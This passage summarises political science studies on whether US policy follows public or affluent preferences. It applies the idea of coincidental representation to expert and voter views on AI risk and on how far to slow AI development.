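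Popular policies often fail in other areas too. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. The preferences of people with average incomes had almost no effect on policy once the study accounted for those of affluent people and organised interest groups.

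Critics accept that the system resists change but question how completely the affluent dominate it. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the two groups may have won equally often. Because the groups agree so often, it is also hard to tell statistically which one politicians are following.

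Enns (2015) argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that two groups can support policies to different degrees but still prefer the same ones, in which case a government that follows one group's order of preference also serves the other. This may apply to experts and voters on AI, since they rank broad classes of risk in a similar order. A government that listened only to experts about which dangers to tackle first might still do much of what voters want. It would be less likely to satisfy voters on how far to slow AI development, because that depends on how serious people think the risks are overall, and the two groups disagree about this.
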